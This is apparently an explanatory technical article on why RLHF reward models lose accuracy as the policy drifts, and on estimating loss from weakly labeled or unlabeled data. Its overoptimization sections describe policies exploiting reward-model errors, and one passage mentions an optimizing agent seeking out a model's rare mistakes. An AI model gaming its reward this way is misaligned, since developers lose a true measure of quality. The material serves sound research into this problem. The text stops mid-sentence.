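# Using unlabeled model outputs to keep preference models accurate as behavior changes

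## What is a reward model, and why does it lose accuracy as the policy changes?

A reward model scores the outputs of a language model. Developers train it to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, so some papers call it a preference model. They then use its scores to train the language model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks such as conversation, advice and most writing, where people can recognize a good answer but nobody can write a rule that checks for one. Such rules often exist in mathematics and programming. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) describes how developers can replace the reward model in those fields with a program that compares each answer with a known correct one.

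### From human choices to a score

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe the standard form of RLHF in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate example responses. This gives them the initial policy, where "policy" means the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each of many prompts, they sample two responses from this policy, ask a person which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. People take no part in this last step, so the policy learns the reward model's mistakes.

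A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into predicted choices. For a prompt $s$ and two responses $a_1$ and $a_0$, the probability that a person prefers $a_1$ is

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $R$ is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

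Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices probable. If $a_w$ is the response the person chose and $a_l$ the other one, the loss on that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(s,a_w) - R_\theta(s,a_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The reward model's risk on a distribution of prompts, responses and human choices is its average loss over that distribution. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks the way people do. Both numbers depend on where the pairs come from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can therefore mislead, because the reward model scores only the current policy's responses during policy training.

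Human choices are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the method, had people pick the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and, on summaries of Reddit posts, with their hired labelers 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement. A reward model that matched every human choice would be fitting a lot of noise.

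### What policy drift changes

Policy drift is the change in the distribution of the policy's outputs as training proceeds. Some drift is the whole point of training. To see what it does to the reward model, write the probability of meeting a particular comparison as a product:

$$P(s)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s)\;\pi(a_0 \mid s)\;P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s).$$

The factors are the probability of the prompt, the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces each response, and the probability that a person prefers $a_1$. The prompts may change when developers collect labels on one set of prompts and train on another, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a separate term for this shift. Drift in the strict sense comes from changes in $\pi$.

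Three things can change as the policy is updated. The responses will change, because the updates are designed to change them. The share of good responses will usually change too. If 30% of the early summaries were accurate and 70% of the later ones are, the class prior (the share of positive cases in a population) has risen from 0.3 to 0.7. With a fixed standard of judgment, this follows from the change in responses, but it matters separately because some statistical methods need the class prior as an input, and an outdated value will make their results less accurate. Finally, people may come to judge the same response differently. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists as reasons cultural shifts, changes in the task, growing user expertise, and new annotators whose tastes were not sampled before.

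Most methods assume that the reward model's inputs change but people's judgments of any given response do not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The assumption seems reasonable for a training run of a few days with the same labelers and instructions, but much less reasonable for a product that runs for a year. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* notes that when judgments do change, a fixed reward model recovers only through training on new preference data.

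### Why old labels stop being enough

Even if preference judgments stay the same, changes in the policy can reduce the reward model's accuracy for two separate reasons, and more data from the old policy addresses only one of them.

The fixable cause is a shortage of labels for the kinds of responses the policy now produces. Responses that are common after training may have been so rare before it that the preference data contain none of them. The developers' choice of pairs also limits what the reward model can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset whose rejected responses are all obviously bad, which may teach a preference for a certain format but nothing about subtle truthfulness. The reward model then gives little useful guidance to a policy that has already stopped making the obvious mistakes. In principle, enough comparisons from the old policy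 would fix this. A language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so an unlimited sample would eventually cover everything, but a sample of 100,000 comparisons will not.

Misspecification, where no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true preferences, is harder to fix. Suppose quality depends only on length, rising up to 200 words and falling after that, and the reward model can represent only straight lines. The old policy writes 50 to 150 words, so the best line slopes upward. A million more comparisons from the old policy would give a more precise estimate of the slope, but it would still be upward. Once the policy writes 250 to 400 words, the best line slopes downward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an example, and mentions policies that wrote very long answers where people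 would have preferred short ones.

Ackermann and colleagues put the point formally. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest risk on the original policy's outputs, the ones that unlimited old data would find, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the lowest risk on the current policy's outputs. Then, by definition,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\text{current}}(\theta^*),$$

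where $\mathcal{L}^{\text{current}}$ is the risk on current outputs. If some $\theta$ matched human preferences exactly, it would be the best choice under both policies and the gap would close. Under misspecification the gap generally stays open however many old comparisons there are. In a toy experiment with a two-dimensional action in place of text, Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model with only four hidden units, far too few for the bumpy true reward. It ranked pairs from the initial policy well. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward first improved and then got worse.

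It is hard to say how misspecified a reward model with billions of parameters is. Gao and colleagues found that reward models hold up better under optimization when they are larger or trained on more comparisons, and that they learn almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The benefit of more data suggests a shortage of labels. The benefit of size could mean that larger models are less misspecified, or just that they generalize better from the same labels.

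### Overoptimization

When a policy trains against a reward model for long enough, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Measuring this with people is expensive because it requires fresh human judgments at many points during training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgment. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

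The gold score rose and later fell. As a measure of how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy: the average, over the current policy's responses, of the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its initial one. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

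The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later decline. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiments cannot show errors in the human judgments themselves.

The pattern also appears in 2026 work with newer kinds of reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model. In one run, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. They also found that judges that reason before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories but usually produced worse policies than judges that answer at once. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. But the result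 does show that accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to a judge's usefulness in training.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measures accuracy more directly than gold scores do. Its reward comes from a model that predicts how proposed research experiments will turn out, and the researchers ran some of those experiments to check the model's rankings. With a frozen predictor, pairwise accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.37 during training, below the 0.5 expected by chance. With a predictor recalibrated on fresh results, it stayed at 0.61 or above. Because the two runs produced different policies, a cleaner comparison uses the same proposals for both predictors. At step 96, this gave an accuracy of 0.46 with the original records and 0.61 with the refreshed ones. A preference model might lose accuracy more slowly or more quickly, since it predicts human preferences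 rather than experimental results.

Reward models don't always lose accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that gave the probability that an answer was correct, and compared its rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small policy produced in training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. This is good evidence that some reward models carry over to new outputs, but the run lasted only 100 steps, and a decline can start later than that. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a grading checklist supplied the reward, the training score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, after which the gold score fell from 31.2% while the training score climbed to 72%.

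### Two usual remedies and their costs

One remedy is to keep the policy near home. The KL penalty is a term that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that produced the labeled pairs. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the modified reward

$$R(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty, and one stated purpose was to stop the policy from leaving the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty is cheap to run. But it does nothing to make the reward model more accurate, and Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping early: at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

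Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits how much it can improve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves an upper bound on the improvement in a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve. With a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain is at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of reward, so doubling this bound takes four times the budget. The number of labeled comparisons, $M$, also limits the gain, and this limit grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%, ignoring constants. In the paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square-root form fits very well, though a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest reward model. In practice, under either form, the distance the policy can safely move grows very slowly with the amount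 of data.

The other remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons on the current policy's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues did this and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. On the Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons from the original model. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, the new comparisons made no difference. Labelers have to be available throughout the run, and training has to pause whenever they fall behind. Ackermann and colleagues call new comparisons "both costly and time-consuming", and their method is one of several that try to do without them.

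Repeated labeling doesn't eliminate the problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold model as the labeler, collecting new comparisons each time. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but some remained, and for most variants the gains shrank after three rounds. Retraining on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but training the reward model then took more compute each round. The curve fitted by Gao and colleagues implies diminishing returns from additional rounds. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

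Another 100,000 unlabeled outputs, responses that no person has judged, cost almost nothing and show in detail how the policy has drifted. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track the distribution of scores and the disagreement among verifiers, neither of which requires a person. But unlabeled outputs carry information only about $\pi(a \mid s)$, how likely the policy is to give each response, and not about $P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s)$, how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Suppose the policy's summaries have doubled in length and their average score has gone up by 1. People may like the longer summaries, or they may find them tedious while the reward model extends an old preference for length past the point where it held. The unlabeled outputs would be the same in both cases, so any method that learns from them has to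 get its knowledge of preferences from old labels, another model or an assumption.

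## How can a loss be estimated without full labels?

Statisticians can estimate a classifier's loss when some or all of the labels are missing, provided they know certain facts about how the data arose. One such fact is the class prior, the fraction of items that belong to each class. For example, if they know that 40% of a policy's responses are good, they can estimate the classifier's loss on bad responses from a sample of good responses and a sample of unlabeled ones. The formulas for these estimates come from binary classification, where every item is either positive or negative. For a language model, a positive item might be a response that a person would call good.

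### Risk and unbiased estimates

A classifier $g$ accepts or rejects each item. Its loss on an item is $\ell_+$ if the right answer is "accept" and $\ell_-$ if the right answer is "reject". The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. Training needs a smoother loss, such as the logarithmic one in the Bradley–Terry model, but the formulas stay the same.

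Let $q$ be the class prior, and let $E_+$ and $E_-$ stand for averages over the positive and the negative items. The risk has one part for each class:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = q\,E_+[\ell_+] + (1-q)\,E_-[\ell_-].$$

With labeled items from both classes, we can estimate the two averages directly. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the risk. A formula that gives 0.04 half the time and 0.24 the other half is unbiased for a risk of 0.14, but it is always off by 0.10. Each formula below is unbiased only if its assumptions hold, and even then its usefulness depends on how widely its results scatter.

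### Known positives and unlabeled data

In positive-unlabeled learning, there are some known positives and an unlabeled sample from the whole population, but no known negatives. Fraud detection often works this way, because investigators confirm some frauds and never look at most other cases. The part of the risk that comes from positives is easy to estimate, but the part that comes from negatives has to be estimated indirectly. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method as follows.

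Treat every unlabeled item as if it were negative, and average the loss. A share $q$ of these items are really positive and the rest really negative, so

$$E_u[\ell_-] = q\,E_+[\ell_-] + (1-q)\,E_-[\ell_-],$$

where $E_u$ is the average over the unlabeled population. Move the positive term to the other side:

$$(1-q)\,E_-[\ell_-] = E_u[\ell_-] - q\,E_+[\ell_-].$$

The left side is the missing part of the risk. Both terms on the right are averages over data that exist: the loss on unlabeled data treated as negative, minus the class prior times the same loss on positives. Putting this into the formula for the risk gives

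$$\mathcal{L}(g) = q\,E_+[\ell_+] + E_u[\ell_-] - q\,E_+[\ell_-].$$

A classifier's error can be estimated without any labeled negatives. Suppose the class prior is 0.4, meaning 40% of items are positive, and the classifier accepts 90% of the known positives and 46% of the unlabeled items. It wrongly rejects 10% of positives, which adds 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 to the error. Treating all unlabeled items as negative would count the accepted 46% as mistakes, but positives account for 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 of that, leaving 0.10 from negatives. The estimated error is therefore 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. Since negatives make up 60% of items, the classifier accepts about one in six of them.

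The result depends heavily on the class prior. Setting it to 0.5 would give 0.05 + 0.46 − 0.45 = 0.06 on the same data, and setting it to 0.3 would give 0.22. In this example, each percentage point of error in the prior moves the estimate by 0.8 points in the opposite direction. Kiryo and colleagues assume the prior is known, and note that others have developed ways to estimate it from the positive and unlabeled data.

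The known positives must also be a random sample of all positives. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, call this a strong and usually unrealistic assumption. The positives that look most like negatives are often the least likely to be labeled. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of the known positives but only 70% of all positives, because the known ones are the easy cases. If it still accepts 46% of the unlabeled items, it must accept 30% of the negatives, and its true error is 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. The formula still gives 0.14, and collecting more data of both kinds would reduce the estimate's random variation without correcting this bias.

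When the assumptions do hold, unlabeled data can be worth a good deal. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on how far a trained classifier falls short of the best one available. With $n_+$ labeled positives, $n_-$ labeled negatives and $n_u$ unlabeled items, the positive-unlabeled bound is lower than the ordinary supervised one when

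$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{n_-}}.$$

If 40% of items are positive and 1,000 positives are labeled, supervised learning needs 2,250 labeled negatives to match the error bound for learning from the same positives and unlimited unlabeled data. If there are only 100,000 unlabeled items, it needs about 1,440. Comparing the bounds indicates which method is likely to do better but doesn't guarantee it. The bounds also assume a model of limited flexibility, and a neural network may not meet that condition.

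### When the estimate falls below zero

A large network trained directly on this estimate can, with enough parameters, memorize which items carry a positive label. It learns to accept all the known positives and starts rejecting unlabeled items, including positive ones. If it accepts 100% of the known positives and 30% of the unlabeled items, the loss on positives is 0 and the negative part is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

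An error rate can't be negative. A network that accepted all positives would accept at least 40% of the unlabeled items, because that many are positive. This network has instead learned to separate labeled items from unlabeled ones, which lowers the estimate. With the zero-one loss, the estimate can fall as low as −0.40, when a network accepts the known positives and nothing else. With a loss that has no upper limit, the estimate has no minimum, so training can lower it indefinitely. Kiryo and colleagues showed this problem with a network that told even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The estimated risk on the training data fell below zero while the risk on new images rose.

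Their correction sets a floor under the negative part:

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}(g) = q\,\widehat{E}_+[\ell_+] + \max\big\{0,\; \widehat{E}_u[\ell_-] - q\,\widehat{E}_+[\ell_-]\big\},$$

where the hats mark averages over the actual sample. In the memorizing network's case, the estimate becomes 0 instead of −0.10. That is still far too low, since the network's error on new items could be large. But the floor removes the incentive to go further. The training procedure does slightly more than stop: when the negative part of a small batch of data falls below a chosen tolerance, it takes a step that pushes that part back up.

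The floor biases the estimate upward. Even for a sound classifier, random samples sometimes put the negative part below zero, and the floor raises those low results without lowering any high ones. The bias is usually tiny. Kiryo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier, it shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. For the classifier in the first example, with 100 positives and 10,000 unlabeled items, their bound implies that the chance of the floor changing the estimate is less than 1 in 100,000. The guarantee is weaker for a classifier that hardly ever accepts a negative, because its true negative part is already close to zero.

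In tests on two image datasets, a collection of newsgroup posts and a standard numerical dataset, only the uncorrected method overfitted. Each test used 1,000 labeled positives and the full training set as unlabeled data. The corrected method also beat ordinary supervised learning on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the newsgroup posts, but the supervised learner had few negatives, such as about 560 for the color photographs.

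Kiryo and colleagues then gave the method class priors that were wrong by up to 20%. On handwritten digits, any error hurt, and guessing too low hurt more than guessing too high. On the other three datasets, a prior 10% too high did as well as the true one or better, and a prior 20% too high did worse only on the newsgroup posts. Their explanation is that an inflated prior triggers the floor more often, which further limits overfitting. The prior still matters, because an inflated one can make a better training target while giving a worse estimate of the error.

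### Two unlabeled sets

A loss can be estimated without any labeled items. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) shows that two unlabeled sets are enough if their class priors are known and different, but one set is never enough.

Their impossibility proof covers classes that don't overlap, and the zero-one loss makes it short. With one unlabeled set, the candidate formulas have the form $a$ × (share rejected) + $b$ × (share accepted), for some fixed $a$ and $b$. A classifier that rejects everything has an error rate of $q$, so $a$ must equal $q$. One that accepts everything has an error rate of $1-q$, so $b$ must equal $1-q$. Now try a perfect classifier on a set with class prior $q_1$. It accepts exactly the positives, and the formula gives

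$$q(1-q_1) + (1-q)\,q_1,$$

which is above zero whenever both classes exist in the population. The right answer is zero, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ works. Knowing $q$ and $q_1$ doesn't help.

A second set supplies a second equation. Write $f_+$ and $f_-$ for the distributions of positive and negative items, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for those of the two sets:

$$f_1 = q_1 f_+ + (1-q_1) f_-, \qquad f_2 = q_2 f_+ + (1-q_2) f_-.$$

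These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Solving them gives

$$f_+ = \frac{(1-q_2)\,f_1 - (1-q_1)\,f_2}{q_1-q_2}, \qquad f_- = \frac{q_1 f_2 - q_2 f_1}{q_1-q_2}.$$

Any average over positives or negatives is now a weighted difference of averages over the two sets. The risk is $q$ times the average loss over positives plus $1 - q$ times the average loss over negatives, where $q$ is the class prior of the population on which the classifier will be used and is also known. Positive-unlabeled learning is the special case where the first set is all positive, so $q_1 = 1$, and the second has the same prior as the population.

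Suppose the priors are 0.6 and 0.5. Then $f_+ = 5f_1 - 4f_2$ and $f_- = 6f_2 - 5f_1$. A classifier that accepts 58% of the first set and 50% of the second accepts 5 × 0.58 − 4 × 0.50 = 90% of positives and 6 × 0.50 − 5 × 0.58 = 10% of negatives. But if chance had raised the 58% to 61%, the formulas would give acceptance rates of 105% for positives and −5% for negatives.

The estimate is noisy because it divides by $q_1 - q_2$, which is only 0.1 here. With 10,000 items in each set, each set's acceptance rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, but the estimated acceptance rate for positives has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the priors were 0.9 and 0.1, that standard error would be less than 0.6 points. Matching that with priors of 0.6 and 0.5 would take about 32 times as much data.

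Errors in the priors grow in the same way, and more data doesn't reduce them. If the second set's true prior were 0.52, the same classifier would accept 51.6% of that set. Someone who assumed 0.5 would estimate that it accepts about 20% of negatives, twice the true rate.

The two sets must also share the same $f_+$ and $f_-$, so that they differ only in their proportions of positives and negatives. Outputs from two successive versions of a policy may well violate this, since training changes what good and bad responses look like as well as how common each is.

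Lu and colleagues used the method to train several kinds of deep network, and it outperformed earlier methods for learning from two unlabeled sets. In an artificial example where the priors were far apart, at 0.9 and 0.4, their classifier was almost identical to one trained on the same number of fully labeled points.

Lu and colleagues note that the priors cannot be estimated from unlabeled data alone. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) describes a method that also requires knowing that one particular unlabeled set, among several, has a higher share of positives than another. This is much easier to find out than the exact shares. The method assigns provisional labels to the items, keeps those it is most confident about, and estimates the priors from them. It then trains a classifier with a formula of the kind above. The result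 therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimated priors, which in turn depends on the provisional labels.

### Comparisons between two items

People often find it easier to rank two items than to judge each by itself. A strict judge and a lenient one might disagree about whether two essays are good but agree on which is better. *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons* (Feng, Shu and colleagues, 2021) derives a risk estimate from such rankings for training a classifier that judges single items. That classifier needs a threshold for "good", which scores fitted to comparisons don't determine, so the method also uses the class prior, the proportion of items that are good.

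In their model, each pair consists of two independent draws from the population. The judge knows the true classes and keeps the pair unless the first item is negative and the second positive. Three kinds of pair remain: both positive, both negative, and positive first. Collect all the first items in one set and all the second items in another, and the result is two unlabeled sets with different shares of positives. With a class prior of 0.4, the share is 53% among first items and 21% among second items. The two-set formula then simplifies to

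$$\mathcal{L}(g) = E_{\text{first}}\big[\ell_+ - q\,\ell_-\big] + E_{\text{second}}\big[\ell_- - (1-q)\,\ell_+\big].$$

The subtracted terms remove the average effect of the negatives among the first items and the positives among the second. No term is divided by a small number, and no single loss has a weight above 1, as in the positive-unlabeled formula. The estimate can still go negative when a flexible model trains on it, so Feng and colleagues either add a floor like the one Kiryo and colleagues use or take absolute values.

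The estimate depends heavily on how the judge handles pairs in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues remark that a judge could swap the two items instead of dropping the pair, but swapping doubles the number of mixed pairs, and the weights in their formula assume dropping. The earlier classifier accepts 90% of positives and one negative in six, and has a true error of 0.14. The formula gives 0.14 if the judge drops wrong-order pairs, but about −0.04 if the judge swaps them. With swapping, the two-set formula gives the correct error when it uses the shares that swapping produces, 64% and 16%.

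The same slip appears in a later paper, *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026), which restates the pairwise formula as unbiased for data in which every pair appears in its correct order. When the classes don't overlap, such data is the swapping case, and the formula is biased.

The model also assumes that the order within a same-class pair is arbitrary. But a person who ranks two good essays puts the better one first, so the good essays among the first items are better than good essays in general. The two sets then no longer contain the same kind of positives.

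### Labels with a known error rate

Sometimes every item has a label and some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that a positive item gets a negative label with probability $e_+$, and that a negative item gets a positive label with probability $e_-$. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to change the loss so that the errors cancel on average, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates their result. For an item with a positive label, replace $\ell_+$ with

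$$\tilde{\ell}_+ = \frac{(1-e_-)\,\ell_+ - e_+\,\ell_-}{1-e_+-e_-},$$

and for an item with a negative label, use the same expression with the plus and minus signs exchanged in the subscripts.

For example, if both error rates are 20% and the classifier accepts an item that is truly positive, the true loss is 0. If the item's label is positive, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1)/0.6 = −1/3. If the label is negative, it is (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0)/0.6 = 4/3. The label is positive 80% of the time and negative 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0, which equals the true loss. As *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, the corrected loss can be negative even when the original never is, which also caused trouble in the positive-unlabeled case.

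With equal error rates and the zero-one loss, the correction is simple arithmetic. If 20% of the labels are wrong and a classifier disagrees with 32% of all the labels, its true error rate is (0.32 − 0.20)/(1 − 2 × 0.20) = 20%. If 40% of the labels were wrong, the divisor would be 0.2, and any sampling error in the measured disagreement rate would be five times as large in the result. At 50%, the divisor would be zero and the labels would carry no information.

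In that symmetric case, the correction changes the estimated error but not which classifier has the lowest error. It can still matter for training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) reports that even mild symmetric noise can make simple models, typically linear ones, little better than random guessing. Flexible models with enough data are affected much less, because the best possible classifier stays the same. For these models, the correction is most useful when one class gets more wrong labels than the other or when data are limited.

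The error rates are hard to obtain. *Peer Loss Functions* describes them as the bottleneck in practice, because earlier methods took them as given or estimated them from clean labels, from several noisy labels per item, or with extra assumptions. The formula also assumes that obvious and borderline cases are equally likely to be mislabeled. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalizes it to error rates that vary from item to item. This removes the restriction in principle, but applying it requires knowing how the rate varies.

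### The common calculation

All four formulas undo a known mixing process. Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning*, make this precise with what they call contamination. The observed distributions are a matrix times the clean ones:

$$\text{observed} = M \times \text{clean}.$$

For two unlabeled sets the matrix equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} f_1 \\ f_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} q_1 & 1-q_1 \\ q_2 & 1-q_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} f_+ \\ f_- \end{pmatrix}.$$

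The loss on clean data can be estimated by multiplying the losses by the inverse matrix and averaging the corrected losses over the observed data. This works because the inverse cancels the matrix that mixed the clean distributions into the observed ones. It also avoids recovering the clean distributions themselves, which would be infeasible for text. A matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(q, 1-q)$ gives the positive-unlabeled formula, and one with the shares of positives among first and second items gives the pairwise formula. For wrong labels, the matrix contains the error rates and acts on the positive and negative parts of a single population.

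A matrix has an inverse only if its determinant is not zero. The determinant is $q_1 - q_2$ for two unlabeled sets and $1 - e_+ - e_-$ for wrong labels, and these are the divisors that made the estimates unstable. Two sets with equal priors give identical rows and a determinant of zero, so they are no better than one set. Pairs labeled only "same class" or "different class" have a similar problem. Tate and colleagues restate an estimator for these pairs that divides by $2q - 1$, so it fails when half the population is positive.

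| Method | Data | Numbers to know in advance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-unlabeled | Some positives and an unlabeled sample | Class prior | Known positives are a random sample of all positives |
| Two unlabeled sets | No labels | Class prior of each set and of the target population | Positives look the same in both sets, and so do negatives |
| Pairwise comparison | Ordered pairs | Class prior | Order depends only on class, and the judge drops wrong-order pairs |
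| Noisy labels | Labels, some of them wrong | Error rate for each class | The chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class |

Chiang and Sugiyama fit fifteen kinds of weak supervision into their framework, and not all of them need an invertible matrix. For some, such as when each item comes with a list of possible labels, they use the probability that each label is the true one, given the item and the observed information. This is mathematically valid, but the requirement is hard to meet because those probabilities are close to what a classifier is supposed to learn.

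### A flaw in how researchers compared these methods

Even researchers who work on these methods have violated the assumptions without noticing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that published comparisons of positive-unlabeled methods were biased because of how researchers built the test data.

The formula of Kiryo and colleagues requires an unlabeled set that represents the whole population. In many experiments, researchers instead labeled some of the positives in a single sample and used the rest of the sample as the unlabeled set. Removing the labeled positives lowers the class prior of the remaining items. If the prior is 0.4 and half the positives get labels, only 25% of the remaining items are positive. The classifier from the first example would accept 35% of them, and the formula would give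 an error of 0.04 + 0.35 − 0.36 = 0.03, while the true error is 0.14.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, methods that assume separate samples got worse as the number of labeled positives rose, although more labels should help. The fix, which takes one line of code, is to put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled set when computing the unlabeled loss. This raised the accuracy of the original unbiased method from 80.2% to 85.9% on one version of an image dataset, and from 66.2% to 77.2% on a harder version. The non-negative method gained about 3.5 points on each, but one newer method lost about a point on the harder version.

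Many papers also chose their methods' settings using validation data that included labeled negatives, which by definition are not available in positive-unlabeled learning. Wang and colleagues repeated the tuning with only positive and unlabeled data, using a version of the same risk formula to estimate accuracy. For most of the seventeen methods, accuracy fell only modestly, but one method fell from 81.8% to 50.2% on the first image task, no better than guessing. No method came first on every dataset and measure. With the fix in place, the two early methods were within two points of the best on the first image task, so some of the apparent progress since 2017 may have come from test data that put the older methods at a disadvantage.

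## Can accuracy be measured from unlabeled outputs alone?

Some accuracy estimates require a class prior or an error rate, which nobody has for a changed policy's outputs. Another possible source of information is agreement between several judges, which are models that pick the better of two responses. If three reward models rank the same unlabeled pairs, how often they agree depends on how accurate they are, and under the right assumption, their accuracy can be calculated from their agreement rates.

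Accuracy cannot be measured from unlabeled outputs without some assumption. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If people later swapped the names of the two digits, the images would stay the same, but a classifier that had been nearly always right would now be nearly always wrong. A reversal in people's preferences would likewise be undetectable from a policy's outputs.

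Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating a model's loss from unlabeled data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that Steinhardt wrote with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, discusses it as a way to handle inputs unlike a model's training data. One alternative is to assume covariate shift, but according to the agenda, nobody can test this assumption without labels, so a system that relies on it could fail silently. Another is to assume that the model family contains the truth, which it often doesn't. Unsupervised risk estimation is one of a group of methods that need assumptions about only part of the problem, in this case the model's errors. It might work even when the inputs change so much that the model can't answer correctly, because it only has to report that the risk is high.

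Rare errors can matter too. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (slides by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017) argues that even if a model is wrong on only 1% of cases, an agent that maximizes the model's output could seek out exactly those cases. A policy trained against a reward model is such an agent.

### Three independent views

Steinhardt and Liang assume that three sources of evidence, which they call views, are independent given the true label. This means that once the label is known, one view's output gives no further information about the others' outputs. The views can be three parts of an input, but three models that read the same input also qualify if their outputs meet this condition.

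The loss must also split into a sum. For an input $x$ and a label $y$,

$$\ell(x,y) = A(x) - h_1(x,y) - h_2(x,y) - h_3(x,y),$$

where $h_v(x,y)$ is the support that view $v$ gives to label $y$. The term $A(x)$ doesn't involve the label, so its average is easy to compute. The logarithmic loss has this form when three networks add their outputs before turning them into probabilities.

The unknown quantities are the shares of each label, $q_j$, and one conditional risk matrix per view:

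$$(M_v)_{ij} = E[h_v(x,i) \mid y=j].$$

This is the average support for label $i$ when the true label is $j$. With these, the risk is

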